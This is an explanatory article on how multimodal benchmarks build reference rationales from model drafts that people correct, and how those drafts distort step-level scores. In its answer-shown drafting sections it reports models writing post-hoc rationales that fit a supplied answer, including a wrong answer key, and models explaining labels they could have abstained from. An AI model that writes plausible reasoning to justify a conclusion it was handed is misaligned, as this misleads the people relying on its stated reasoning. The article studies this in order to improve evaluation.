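# Model-drafted reference rationales in multimodal benchmarks and their correction by people

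## What a reference rationale is and how it scores a model

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images or video together with text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A typical benchmark item has a picture or clip, a question about it, and a correct answer withheld from the model. These answers form the answer key, and the simplest score is the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the key.

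Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On a question about a bar chart, the chain might give the heights of two bars and then the difference between them. An answer key can't be used to check these steps, so some benchmarks also store a reference rationale for each question. This is a chain of correct steps that software compares with the model's own.

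### Why grade the steps at all

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a video benchmark distinct from the image benchmark VRC-Bench, gives an example. The task is to count the news anchors in a clip. There are two, a man who opens the report and a woman who appears in the studio at around 2:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also answered two, but it missed the woman and counted a second man, speaking in a warehouse, who is not an anchor. A benchmark that checks only answers would have given it full marks.

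Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, found hallucinations, meaning content that conflicts with the facts, the image or the logic of the argument, in the reasoning behind fewer than 15% of right answers and more than 30% of wrong ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, measured errors behind right answers more exactly, because they built their questions from chart values they had already verified. They trained five fairly small models to write down the relevant values before answering. On simple two-value chart questions, 2.7% to 6.3% of the correct answers still came with a wrong value. On a harder mix of tasks, tested on three of the models, the range was 6.9% to 18.2%. So most right answers rest on correct facts, but the exceptions are common enough to matter when two models are only a few points apart.

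A stored solution gives the scoring model a basis for judging another model's reasoning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MME-CoT* that many visual questions are too hard for the scoring model itself, so even a strong model has no basis for judging an attempt if it is only asked whether the reasoning looks sound. *MMReason* (2025), another benchmark with step-by-step solutions, compares scoring against a reference to a teacher marking a student's working.

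### From draft to reference

These benchmarks are built in much the same way. The builders choose items, often from existing datasets. A strong model, the drafting model, then writes a draft rationale for each item, a step called pre-annotation. Human reviewers check each draft and repair or replace it, and the corrected version becomes the reference rationale. Finally, the builders run other models on the questions and compare the models' steps with those in the reference rationales.

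Builders also have to decide whether the drafting model sees the correct answer (answer-shown drafting) or only the question (answer-blind drafting). *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the options and the answer, and requests three distinct reasoning paths. Jiang and colleagues also showed the answer, and report that this produced more accurate rationales. The risk is that a model given the answer can write steps that lead to it whatever the picture shows.

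Benchmark builders use model drafts to save labour. Qi and colleagues needed 4,078 reference steps for 1,034 questions. CRYSTAL, the benchmark in Barrios and Jin's *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), has 6,372 questions with an average of 11.6 steps each, or about 74,000 steps in total. Few research groups could pay people to write that many from scratch. STEPSTEM, the benchmark of graduate-level science problems in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), relied more on people and has only 283 problems. Eight experts collected the problems with their standard solutions, and used a model mainly to cut the solutions into steps and label them.

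Huang and colleagues say that having people correct model drafts combines the scale of automatic generation with the reliability of human supervision. The method clearly provides scale, but its reliability depends on how reviewers check the drafts. Reading a draft saves time over writing one only if the reading is quick, and properly checking a claim about a picture means looking at the picture again. Many reference steps make such claims; in VCR-Bench, 68% describe something visible in the video, and the rest draw inferences from it.

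### Recall, precision and F1

Two questions arise when a model's reasoning is set beside a reference. How much of the reference did the model cover? And how much of what the model wrote was right? Step recall answers the first and step precision the second:

Step recall = reference steps found in the model's reasoning ÷ all reference steps

Step precision = model steps that match the reference ÷ all model steps counted

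A model can push up either number cheaply. If it writes one safe step and stops, its precision is perfect and its recall poor. If it writes down everything it can think of, recall rises while precision falls. Benchmarks therefore usually combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.3, their ordinary average is 0.6 but F1 is only 0.45.

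Benchmarks differ in how they count a model's steps when computing precision. Suppose a model writes six steps. Three match the reference, one contradicts it, and two concern things the reference does not mention. Qi and colleagues exclude the two unmentioned steps as irrelevant, so precision is 3 out of 4 (0.75). Barrios and Jin count every unmatched step against the model, so precision is 3 out of 6 (0.50). Jiang and colleagues also credit a step that is missing from the reference if it is logically correct or describes the image faithfully. If both extra steps meet that test, precision is 5 out of 6 (0.83). Precision figures from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

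Scoring also requires a way to decide what counts as a match. One method uses a judge model, a language model that receives the reference and the reasoning under test and decides whether each step matches. The instructions can be strict. Qi and colleagues accept a match only if the content is entirely correct, including the timing of events and the identity of the people and objects involved. The other method is text similarity. An embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, and software pairs up the sentences whose lists are close enough (in CRYSTAL, a cosine similarity of at least 0.35). Text similarity takes little compute and gives the same result every time. A judge model can follow an argument, but it may also make mistakes.

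### A four-step example

In an invented item, a bar chart shows how many books a library lent each month, and the question is whether it lent more in March or April. The March bar stands at 60 thousand and the April bar at 45 thousand, but the drafting model misread the April bar as 40 thousand, and no reviewer noticed. Two models take the test. Model A reads the chart correctly, and Model B makes the same mistake as the drafting model.

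| Step | Reference rationale | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The bars show loans in thousands | match | match |
| 2 | March stands at 60 | match | match |
| 3 | April stands at 40 (the chart shows 45) | writes 45: no match | writes 40: match |
| 4 | March is higher, so the answer is March | match | match |
| Step recall | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Both models answer "March", so they score the same against the answer key. The step score wrongly ranks Model B above Model A. Precision does not correct this. Model A's correct reading contradicts the reference, so Model A gets 3 of 4 on precision too, and its F1 is 0.75, compared with 1 for Model B.

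The misreading survived because the question asked only for a comparison, and the error did not change the answer. If the question had asked for the two months' total, the reference would have ended at 100 instead of the answer key's 105, and a reviewer comparing the two would have noticed the error. Wang and colleagues print a similar real case, in which a model miscounts one of three groups of objects but still correctly identifies the second largest.

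Errors in the reference steps limit how high an accurate model can score over a whole benchmark. If 5% of all reference steps misstate the picture, a model that reads every picture correctly can cover at most 95% of the steps. A model that shares the drafting model's errors can cover more.

A judge model that never sees the chart can't notice the mistake and overrule the reference. The judge in MM-THEBench works from text alone, on the grounds that the reference already supplies the steps, so the reference is its only evidence of what the image contains. Even a judge that could work out the correct answer may follow a false reference instead. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five leading models mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions, and in one condition supplied deliberately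 false solutions. The marks moved away from those of human markers, which the researchers take as a sign that the models followed the supplied solutions. The models still ranked the answers in roughly the same order as people did. However, that ranking covered a large pool of answers to different questions, so it does not rule out a reversal like the one between Model A and Model B, where two models answer the same item and only one of them shares the reference's error.

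Text similarity also fails to distinguish numbers reliably. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on pairs of sentences that differed only in a number. Given a question such as who owns over 15% of a company, the embedding models had to place "20%" closer to the question than "5%". They managed this 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study did not test step matching, but its results imply that "April stands at 45" and "April stands at 40" would very probably count as the same step in the library chart example. Model A would then get its fourth mark despite the faulty reference. A model that misread the chart when the reference was right would also get the mark, so this kind of matching can barely detect misread values.

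### Wrong, incomplete, or one of several

The reference in the library example is wrong because one of its steps is false. A reference can also be incomplete, when its steps are all true but leave out something the argument needs. A sound solution can still score low against a true and complete reference if the model solved the problem a different way.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) distinguishes wrong reasoning from incomplete reasoning in 386 human-written solutions to text-only logic problems. Each step in these solutions lists the premises it rests on. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a solver checked whether each one followed from its listed premises. Only 202 of the solutions (52.3%) passed every check. However, 191 of the 230 failed steps did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so those claims were sound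 but the writer had listed too little support or the wrong support. Ansari and Liza checked the other 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to faulty translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's annotations.

Incomplete support was therefore about nine times as common as faulty reasoning. An incomplete list of premises is a milder fault than a missing step, and logic problems have no image to misread, so the ratio may not carry over to charts and videos. The study is still relevant to judging model drafts, because the alternative to a corrected draft is a rationale that a person wrote from scratch, which can also have faults.

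An incomplete reference distorts scores less visibly than a wrong one. If the reference omits a valid step, a model that also skips it loses no recall, while a model that includes it gets no credit and, under CRYSTAL's rule, loses precision.

When a problem can be solved in several ways, a single reference rationale can underrate a correct solution, even if the reference is also correct. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic problems, has 1,379 cases with a mean of 192 valid reasoning paths each, though the number varies by type of problem from about 5 to nearly 800. It stores a set of minimal derivations for each answer, because a single one could penalise correct reasoning that differs from it. STEPSTEM has a second reference solution for 72 of its 283 problems and a third for 14. One of these problems asks for the angular momentum of two rotating masses. A solver can compute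 a cross product for each mass and add the results, or can use the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass is distributed. Both routes give the same vector but share few intermediate steps. Of two models that answered correctly, one came closer to the first solution and the other to the second, so scoring them against only one solution would have underrated one of the models.

When a problem has several reference solutions, STEPSTEM scores a model against each one separately and keeps the best result. Jiang and colleagues asked their annotators to write down every method they could find, and they compute recall in the same way. Barrios and Jin concede that CRYSTAL's references may not capture all valid paths.

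Keeping the best score is fair to unusual but correct solutions, but it makes it more important that every stored path is correct. Suppose a drafting model writes three paths for a question, and reviewers miss a misreading in one of them. A model that repeats the misreading gets full recall on that path, and the two correct paths don't lower its score.

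## VRC-Bench and MME-CoT: GPT-4o drafts corrected by hand

One group released VRC-Bench in January 2025, and another released MME-CoT in February. Both are image benchmarks with reference rationales that GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. The main difference is that GPT-4o received the correct answer along with the question for MME-CoT, but apparently had to find the answer itself for VRC-Bench.

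### VRC-Bench: GPT-4o works out the answer

Thawakar, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) introduce VRC-Bench in *LlamaV-o1*, alongside their own multimodal model. They took questions from existing datasets in eight categories, including mathematics, charts, scanned documents and medical images. Their counts for each source add up to 1,002 questions. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps and a final answer for each question. A team of verifiers then reviewed the steps and answers, corrected errors and added missing steps. They dropped items that still had fewer than three steps, apart from some in the mathematics dataset MathVista that need only two. The finished benchmark has 4,173 steps, or about four per question.

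Thawakar and colleagues' appendix includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that GPT-4o received before each question. The prompt requires a series of actions, an explanation of how to carry out each one, and a final answer, but it does not include the correct answer. It also requires the response "None of the choices provided" if every option is wrong, which would make little sense if GPT-4o already had the answer. This suggests that GPT-4o drafted the rationales without seeing the correct answer, although Thawakar and colleagues could have supplied it in the message containing the question, which they do not print.

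The VRC-Bench paper reports that verifiers corrected over 25% of the data, but doesn't say whether they counted questions or steps. If they counted questions, the figure seems low. GPT-4o got 59.28% of the final answers right on the finished benchmark. If it was about as accurate when it drafted the rationales without seeing the answers, about 400 of the 1,002 drafts ended in a wrong answer, and the verifiers must have corrected at least 40% of the questions. "Over 25%" would still be true, but it would be an odd way to report that. The figure may refer to steps, or GPT-4o may have had more help with its drafts than the printed prompt shows.

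Thawakar and colleagues print eight of the finished references, which give some idea of what the verifiers accepted. One question shows an object made of blocks and asks which of four figures is its reflection. The reference lists steps to observe how the blocks are arranged, visualise a reflection, compare the options and check the alignment, then gives B as the answer. It never describes the blocks or explains why B is right. The references for a pie chart and an advertisement have the same fault, because every step is an instruction and the finding appears only in the final answer.

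The system prompt probably caused this, because it calls for actions rather than findings. A verifier looking for false statements would find none in these steps, but they are of little use for scoring. A model that lists the same four actions and then chooses C agrees with the reference everywhere except in its answer. If a model correctly describes the blocks, its claims can't be confirmed against the reference. The minimum length wasn't applied consistently either. The reference for a photograph of swamp football has only two steps, although the item is in the cultural category, not mathematics.

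### MME-CoT: GPT-4o explains a known answer

Jiang and colleagues provided references only for the 837 of MME-CoT's 1,130 questions that take several steps of inference. The other 293 mainly test whether a model recognises what is in an image. For each of the 837, GPT-4o wrote a rationale and captions for the image.

Annotators then used the drafts to write what Jiang and colleagues call key steps, the steps a solver must complete to reach the correct answer. They simplified each one, keeping only core conclusions and relevant image details. This left 3,865 key steps, about 4.6 per question. Of these, 2,667 are conclusions and 1,198 describe the image.

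A geometry item shows the result. It has a picture of two triangles, the larger with sides labelled 45 and 15 and the smaller with one side labelled 3, and asks for the length of side DE. The first key step records the labels. The next two state that the triangles are similar and that their sides are therefore in proportion. The fourth gives DE as 9 (option D), and the fifth says that the correct answer is D. A model's reasoning can match or fail to match each of these claims, unlike VRC-Bench's instructions to observe and compare. However, the last two steps only state the answer, so a model that wrote only "D: 9" would still score 40% on step recall.

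The annotators also checked and corrected a separate set of 1,579 captions. The judge model uses these captions to decide whether to credit an observation that is missing from the key steps, so a mistake left in a caption could lead it to deny a model credit for reading the picture correctly.

If GPT-4o failed to produce a reasonable rationale, the annotators solved the problem themselves. They also had to list every valid method, which made their work much more demanding than proofreading because they had to understand each problem independently of the draft. In describing the process, Jiang and colleagues do not give the share of drafts that annotators changed or the number of problems they solved from scratch.

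### GPT-4o as judge and test-taker

In both benchmarks, GPT-4o also judges other models' reasoning and is one of the models tested. VRC-Bench's judge model compares each response with the reference and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of ten attributes, such as faithfulness, redundancy and missing steps. The step score is the average. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge, but the code in its appendix calls the smaller GPT-4o mini. In that code the judge receives only text, as does the judge in MM-THEBench.

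The step scores rank the models differently from the final answers:

| Model | Final answers correct (%) | Step score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.35 | 72.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.16 | 74.08 |
| GPT-4o | 59.28 | 76.68 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 56.49 | 68.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.39 | 74.05 |

Among all ten models tested, GPT-4o is fourth on final answers and first on steps. GPT-4o mini rises from sixth to third. (Gemini 1.5 Pro has exactly the same two scores as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks like a copying error.)

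One would expect this if the references still resembled GPT-4o's drafts. Verifiers who correct errors have no reason to change the order, wording or size of correct steps, so GPT-4o's later responses should fit the references better than equally good reasoning from another company's model. A judge from the same family may add to the advantage. Or OpenAI's models may simply have written better steps. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to score the same responses against references drafted by a different model.

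MME-CoT shows a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4o had the highest step recall, at 51.2%. Two models trained for long reasoning, QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B, answered slightly more of the reasoning questions correctly (41.0% and 41.8%, against 40.6% for GPT-4o) but had lower recall, at 50.5% and 49.2%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such models sometimes skip steps on the way to a correct answer. The gap in recall is small enough that GPT-4o's role in drafting the key steps could also explain it. I expect this effect to be weaker than in VRC-Bench because the annotators removed most of GPT-4o's phrasing.

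### Should the drafting model see the answer?

The technique goes back to *STaR* (2022), a method for training a language model on its own reasoning. The model first tries to solve each problem unaided, writing a rationale as it goes. Where it fails, it receives the correct answer and writes a rationale that leads to it. The researchers then train the model on the successful rationales from both steps and repeat the cycle. MME-CoT also has a model write rationales from the correct answers, but does this for every question and has people correct the output.

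GPT-4o's test results show why supplying the answers was attractive. It got 40.6% of MME-CoT's reasoning questions right when it wrote out its steps. Without the answers, about 500 of the 837 drafts would probably have reached a wrong conclusion, and annotators would have had to find the error in each or start again. With the answers, nearly all the drafts should at least reach the right conclusion. Jiang and colleagues report a gain in accuracy but give no figures for it.

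The drawback of showing the model the answer is that a correct conclusion is no longer evidence that the steps are sound. When the model drafts without the answer, software can easily compare its conclusion with the answer key and flag a mismatch for the reviewer. When the model has the answer, the draft nearly always passes this check, because a model that cannot get from one step to the next can assert the next step anyway to reach the known conclusion. Showing the answer therefore removes most wrong conclusions, which are the easiest errors to detect, but reviewers still have to find misread images and logical gaps.

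These errors are most likely on problems that the drafting model can't solve. When Jiang and colleagues sorted candidate questions, they tested GPT-4o on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems and one of MME-CoT's sources. When it wrote out its steps, GPT-4o solved 25% of the mathematics problems and 4% of the physics problems. The questions they kept may be easier, since they excluded any that needed complex specialist theorems. Still, a model that solves so few physics problems will often lack a valid route to the answer, even when it is given the answer.

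Answer-blind drafts can also reach the right answer by luck. *STaR* notes that tasks where guesses are often correct, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor rationales, and calls filtering them out an open problem. One VRC-Bench question asks whether ethane is an element or a compound, and a guess would be right half the time. Agreement with the answer key is stronger evidence of sound reasoning on free-form questions, which make up 406 of MME-CoT's 837 questions. OMIBench draws many answer-blind drafts and keeps those that reach the correct answer, which reduces the labour but does not reduce the problem of lucky guesses.

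### How a wrong answer key produces a false rationale

Answer-shown drafting also assumes that the answer key is right. In an invented item, a line graph shows temperatures at a weather station of 12° at 9 a.m., 19° at noon and 21° at 1 p.m. The question is how much the temperature rose between 9 a.m. and noon. The correct answer is 7°, but the person who wrote the key used the 1 p.m. value by mistake and entered 9°.

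| Step | What the graph shows | Answer-blind draft | Answer-shown draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12° at 9 a.m. | 12° at 9 a.m. | 12° at 9 a.m. |
| 2 | 19° at noon | 19° at noon | 21° at noon |
| 3 | A rise of 7° | 19 − 12 = 7 | 21 − 12 = 9 |
| Matches the answer key (9°)? | no | no | yes |

The answer-blind draft reaches a different answer from the answer key, so a reviewer has a reason to look at the graph and can discover the mistake. The answer-shown draft gives the reviewer no such reason, because its subtraction is correct and its conclusion matches the answer key. Its only false statement is the reading at noon, and a reviewer has to go back to the graph to notice it.

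If the draft becomes the reference, a model that reads the graph correctly still loses the mark for the answer, as it would have anyway, but it now also matches only one of the three reference steps.

A drafting model might instead object that 9° is wrong. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) provides some evidence on how often models raise such objections. Four language models were given 500 items from a text task in which the label says whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. They had to explain each of the three labels, but could abstain if they could not reasonably justify one. Three of the models explained an average of 3.00 labels per item and the fourth explained 2.87, compared with 1.76 for human annotators.

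Some items are ambiguous, which is why the human figure is above one, so not every extra explanation defends a wrong label. But it is unlikely that all three labels were reasonable for almost every item. One model sometimes wrote that the passage did not support the label. Zuo and colleagues removed 17 such responses and kept 4,022 of its explanations. The models were fairly modest and the task had no images, so a current multimodal model might object more often. Still, the result shows that permission to abstain is not enough to make a model refuse to explain a bad answer.

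The same models then scored how well each explanation supported its label, from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when the models saw one explanation at a time, and from 0.50 to 0.73 when they saw all their explanations for the item together. A weak justification apparently looks better when there is no alternative to compare it with, and there normally isn't one when a model drafts a rationale after being shown the answer.

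### Tests of reasoning written with the answer in view

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far a visible answer steers the reasoning. They worked with text only, and their aim was to produce training data. One of their measures looks at each token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at a time:

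Dependence on the answer = uncertainty about the next token without the answer − uncertainty with the answer

The average over a whole rationale is high if the answer makes the wording much easier to predict. A second measure counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning.

An obvious remedy, telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, slightly reduced the overlap in words, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the researchers' scale, but raised the token-by-token dependence from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. That explanation is an analogy, but the measurements give benchmark builders reason for caution, since a draft can read more like a genuine derivation while depending more heavily on the answer.

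A different instruction worked better. The model first wrote an outline that gave the purpose of each step but no values, such as "calculate the ratio", and then wrote the full reasoning from the outline. Dependence on the answer fell to 33.3, and the overlap in words fell to 30.3. VRC-Bench's reference for the reflected blocks resembles such an outline without the full reasoning.

Peng and colleagues also trained other models on the reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 70.0 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before training and 33.3 after training on ordinary answer-shown reasoning. That drop overstates the harm from showing the answer, because the training data also contained little competition mathematics. A fairer comparison used 16,000 examples and a test of open-ended requests. Training on answer-blind reasoning led to a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for ordinary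 answer-shown reasoning and 48.2 for the outline method, which also shows the model the answer.

So how a model uses the answer seems to matter more than whether it sees the answer. None of these experiments checked whether the individual steps were true, which is what matters in a reference rationale. An outline also would not stop a model from misreading a graph to fit a wrong answer key.

The original *STaR* procedure is a more direct safeguard because the model attempts every problem before it sees any answers. If GPT-4o had first attempted the MME-CoT questions without the answers, the results would have identified the questions it could not solve alone, as well as any where it was right and the answer key was wrong. Annotators could then have read those drafts most closely.

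## OMIBench: sixteen drafts per problem and three grades of repair

*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), released in April, uses much the same safeguard. Its drafting model attempts each problem up to sixteen times without the answer, and is given the answer only if every attempt fails. The benchmark contains more than 1,300 olympiad problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with an average of three images each. One biology problem, about where Australia's feral rabbits came from, pairs a picture of rabbits at a waterhole with a genetic tree.

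Most source competitions provide only final answers or brief solution sketches, so the team had to produce the reference rationales. OMIBench's main scores depend on the models' own answers and reasoning, not on these references. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o rates how closely a model's reasoning follows the reference on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that reaches the right answer by significantly different logic gets only 2, so this rating penalises the alternative solutions that STEPSTEM accommodates with extra references.

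### Sixteen attempts and a filter

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts the solutions at a temperature of 0.6, which makes them vary but keeps each one coherent. Software keeps every draft whose final answer matches the answer key. If none match, the team adds the official answer or a reference solution to the prompt, and Gemini writes a new draft. Software also discards drafts that are shorter than 50 tokens (about 40 words) or that only paraphrase the question or the answer.

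This account comes from the appendix. The main text says Gemini wrote its first sixteen solutions "given the reference", which would mean it was shown the answer for every draft. The appendix is more plausible, because its prompt has no place for a reference and the fallback would make little sense if Gemini already had one.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many problems needed the fallback. On the finished benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44% on the measure that requires both a correct answer and sound reasoning, ranging from 24% in chemistry to 66% in biology. Sixteen attempts should produce a match on many more problems than one attempt does, but not on every problem. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), which studies the same sample-and-filter method as a way to produce training data, found that on some problems a model fails often and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time.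 The fallback was therefore probably most common in chemistry, where Gemini scored lowest.

The paper also gives two figures for the labour saved. The appendix says that model drafting reduced human effort by about 60% compared with writing every rationale by hand. The main text says about 20%, but in a sentence about the fallback, so the smaller figure may cover only that step. The paper doesn't report hours worked or explain how the team measured the saving for either figure.

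### Five checks

Reviewers see the problem, the correct answer, the official solution if there is one, and one or more drafts. If no draft is correct, they see three incorrect ones instead. The guidelines list five checks for every draft: concepts, computation, completeness, agreement with the final answer, and clarity.

An invented item shows what each check covers. One picture shows a 2 kg cart at rest on a frictionless track, and the other is a graph of the force pushing it, which is 6 N for the first 3 seconds and zero afterwards. The task is to find the cart's speed after 5 seconds. Force times time gives the momentum, 6 × 3 = 18 kg·m/s, and dividing by the mass gives 9 m/s. All the faulty drafts below end in 9 m/s, so they would pass the answer filter.

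| Check | Fault in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Concepts | It says the cart stops accelerating at 3 seconds because it has reached its top speed, when in fact the force has stopped |
| Computation | It writes 6 × 3 = 16, then 16 ÷ 2 = 9 |
| Completeness | It goes straight from "6 N for 3 seconds" to "9 m/s" |
| Agreement with the answer | Its steps lead to 15 m/s, but its last line gives 9 m/s |
| Clarity | It calls the speed *v* in one step and *u* in the next, and works it out twice |

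None of the five checks explicitly covers visual grounding. Suppose Gemini misreads the graph as 9 N for 2 seconds. It then calculates 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 ÷ 2 = 9, so the draft would still have the right concept, correct arithmetic, no missing steps and the right answer. Under the guidelines, reviewers must verify that a draft interprets the problem's constraints correctly, and a careful reviewer may take this to include the pictures, but reviewers don't have to compare each stated value with the image.

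This is a serious omission in a benchmark about images. Chen and colleagues analysed wrong answers from the models they tested. Misread images and failures to connect one image with another accounted for 42% of the errors according to the main text, and 65% according to the appendix.

### Three grades of repair

After the checks, the reviewer chooses one of three actions. *Accept with minor edits* is for a sound draft with small faults of wording or notation, such as the draft that switches between *v* and *u*. *Substantive revision* is for a draft with the right approach and a local fault. For example, the reviewer would change 16 to 18 in the second draft in the table, or add the missing calculation to the third.

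Reviewers use *complete rewrite* for a draft whose approach is fundamentally wrong. For example, a draft for the cart problem might add the force to the time, 6 + 3 = 9, and call the result a speed. The answer is right, but no local correction can make the argument valid. The reviewer would write a new rationale, keeping anything useful from the old one, such as a correct reading of the graph.

Under the guidelines, reviewers should choose the least intrusive action that produces a good rationale. If they are unsure whether to revise or rewrite, they should rewrite when the existing structure gets in the way.

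Counts of how often reviewers chose each action would help measure the quality of the drafts, because they would separate small fixes, such as a changed symbol, from new solutions. A simple correction rate counts both alike. Chen and colleagues do not report these counts. Their appendix refers readers to a table for "rationale distributions", but that table contains only the models' test scores.

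The closest evidence in the paper is a separate check of solutions by o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 problems, in which people found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. Those solutions had not been through an answer filter, so the drafts that reached OMIBench's reviewers were probably better. Still, the figure suggests that many drafts needed more than minor edits.

### Who reviewed the drafts

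The reviewers were graduate students or experts in relevant fields, each with competition experience and training to at least bronze-medal level. They also had to agree with an expert's judgements on at least 80% of a 30-item test, so they could differ on up to six items. Luck has some influence with so few items. A candidate who would agree with the expert 70% of the time in the long run has about a 16% chance of passing.

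These requirements are stricter than any that Thawakar and colleagues or Jiang and colleagues describe for their reviewers, and the problems are hard enough to justify them. Chen and colleagues asked two experts, both graduate students in scientific fields, to solve 52 of the problems, and the two got 81% and 83% right. OMIBench's reviewers had the correct answers, but people who sometimes fail to solve such problems may also miss a subtle gap in a solution.

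A second, blinded reviewer then examined each item in its final form, rated it on a five-point scale and flagged any defects. According to the paper, this two-person review cost $5 per sample. If the two reviewers disagreed about whether the solution was valid, or their ratings differed by at least two points, the item went to a senior expert, who could keep the first version, adopt the second reviewer's changes or rewrite the item.

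Items go to the senior expert only when the two reviewers disagree, so an error that both miss is not escalated. As a partial safeguard, senior reviewers re-examined a random 5% of the new or changed items each week without knowing who had worked on them. Chen and colleagues say these procedures allowed them to estimate the residual error rate, but they don't publish an estimate. They report a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of nearly 0.86. That is high, but agreement would include cases where both reviewers accepted an error like the misread force graph.

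### How guesses pass the answer filter

A lucky guess passes the answer filter, and sixteen attempts give luck many chances.

A random guess on a four-option question is wrong 75% of the time. Sixteen independent guesses are all wrong with a probability of 0.75^16, or about 1%. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

1 − 0.75^16 ≈ 0.99

So a model that only guessed would almost always produce at least one draft that passes. On average it would produce four, and OMIBench's filter would keep them all.

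The 99% figure assumes random guessing, which Gemini does not do, so it is not an estimate of how often this happened. When Gemini keeps choosing the same wrong option, sixteen attempts are hardly better than one. But models do pick correct options for bad reasons, as *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports of a medical model. On OMIBench, InternVL3.5-1B, a very small model, scored 22% when only the final answer counted and 9% when the reasoning also had to be sound. Chen and colleagues inspected cases where the two measures disagreed and found that weaker models often choose the correct option after flawed reasoning.

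Open-ended answers are safer because there is no short list to guess from: the cart's speed could be any number. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt solves the problem soundly, and *g* the chance that an unsound attempt still ends in the right answer. Then:

Unsound share of matching drafts = (1 − *a*) × *g* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *g*)

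The table below applies the formula to a four-option question, where *g* is 25% for a pure guess, and to an open-ended question, where *g* is assumed to be 1%.

| Attempts that solve the problem soundly | Unsound share, four options | Unsound share, open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 8% |
| 1% | 96% | 50% |

The open-ended format helps a great deal at every level of difficulty, but half of the matching drafts would still be unsound on a problem that the model almost never solves. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, but extra attempts matter because they produce matches on harder problems, where a match is weaker evidence.

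Rao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before an answer matched, and had three mathematics PhDs judge 100 matching solutions from each group. The PhDs rejected 28% of the solutions when a match came within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. With samples of this size, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model, so its rates may be lower, although olympiad problems with several images are also harder. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported the same trend with difficulty in an early count. On average, 8% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, and the figure was 30% at the hardest level.

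Rao and colleagues give an extreme example from another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The problem asks for 1/*b*, where *b* is the decimal part of √2. One of the model's solutions calculates 2.42, breaks down into strings of unrelated words, and then gives a final answer of 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places. A human reviewer would reject this solution at once, but flawed drafts that read fluently are more troublesome. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found models using heuristic guesses instead of rigorous reasoning on olympiad mathematics.

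Open-ended answers also need a strict comparison with the key. OMIBench's matching rule accepts a formula if it shares at least 75% of its characters, in order, with the correct one. In one physics problem the reference answer is *x* = *R*(θ + sin θ), and Gemini 3 Pro gave *x* = *R*(θ − sin θ). The formulas differ in one character out of eleven, so the rule would accept the wrong one. Chen and colleagues say they filtered drafts under the "official evaluation protocol". If this included the 75% rule, some drafts with wrong answers reached the reviewers, who would have had to notice errors like the changed sign.

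Sampling many drafts also makes a wrong answer key harder to catch, because one of the drafts is more likely to match the key and hide the error. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct answers in a training set with "0". Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution matching the false answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. Zero is easy to reach by mistake, so this probably overstates the risk for a typical error in a key. In OMIBench, a wrong key that none of the sixteen attempts matched would go into the fallback prompt, and Gemini would write a rationale for it.

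The number of matches among the sixteen attempts could help reviewers decide which drafts to read most closely. Gemini can probably solve an open-ended problem that has fifteen matches, but a draft from a problem with only one match is suspect. The threshold has to be higher on a four-option question, because guessing alone produces about four matches on average and eight or more only about 3% of the time. The filter already produces this count, but Chen and colleagues don't list it among the things the reviewers saw.

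## M3CoTBench: medical image rationales reviewed by doctors

For M3CoTBench, a model checked every reference rationale, and medical specialists examined the steps it flagged.

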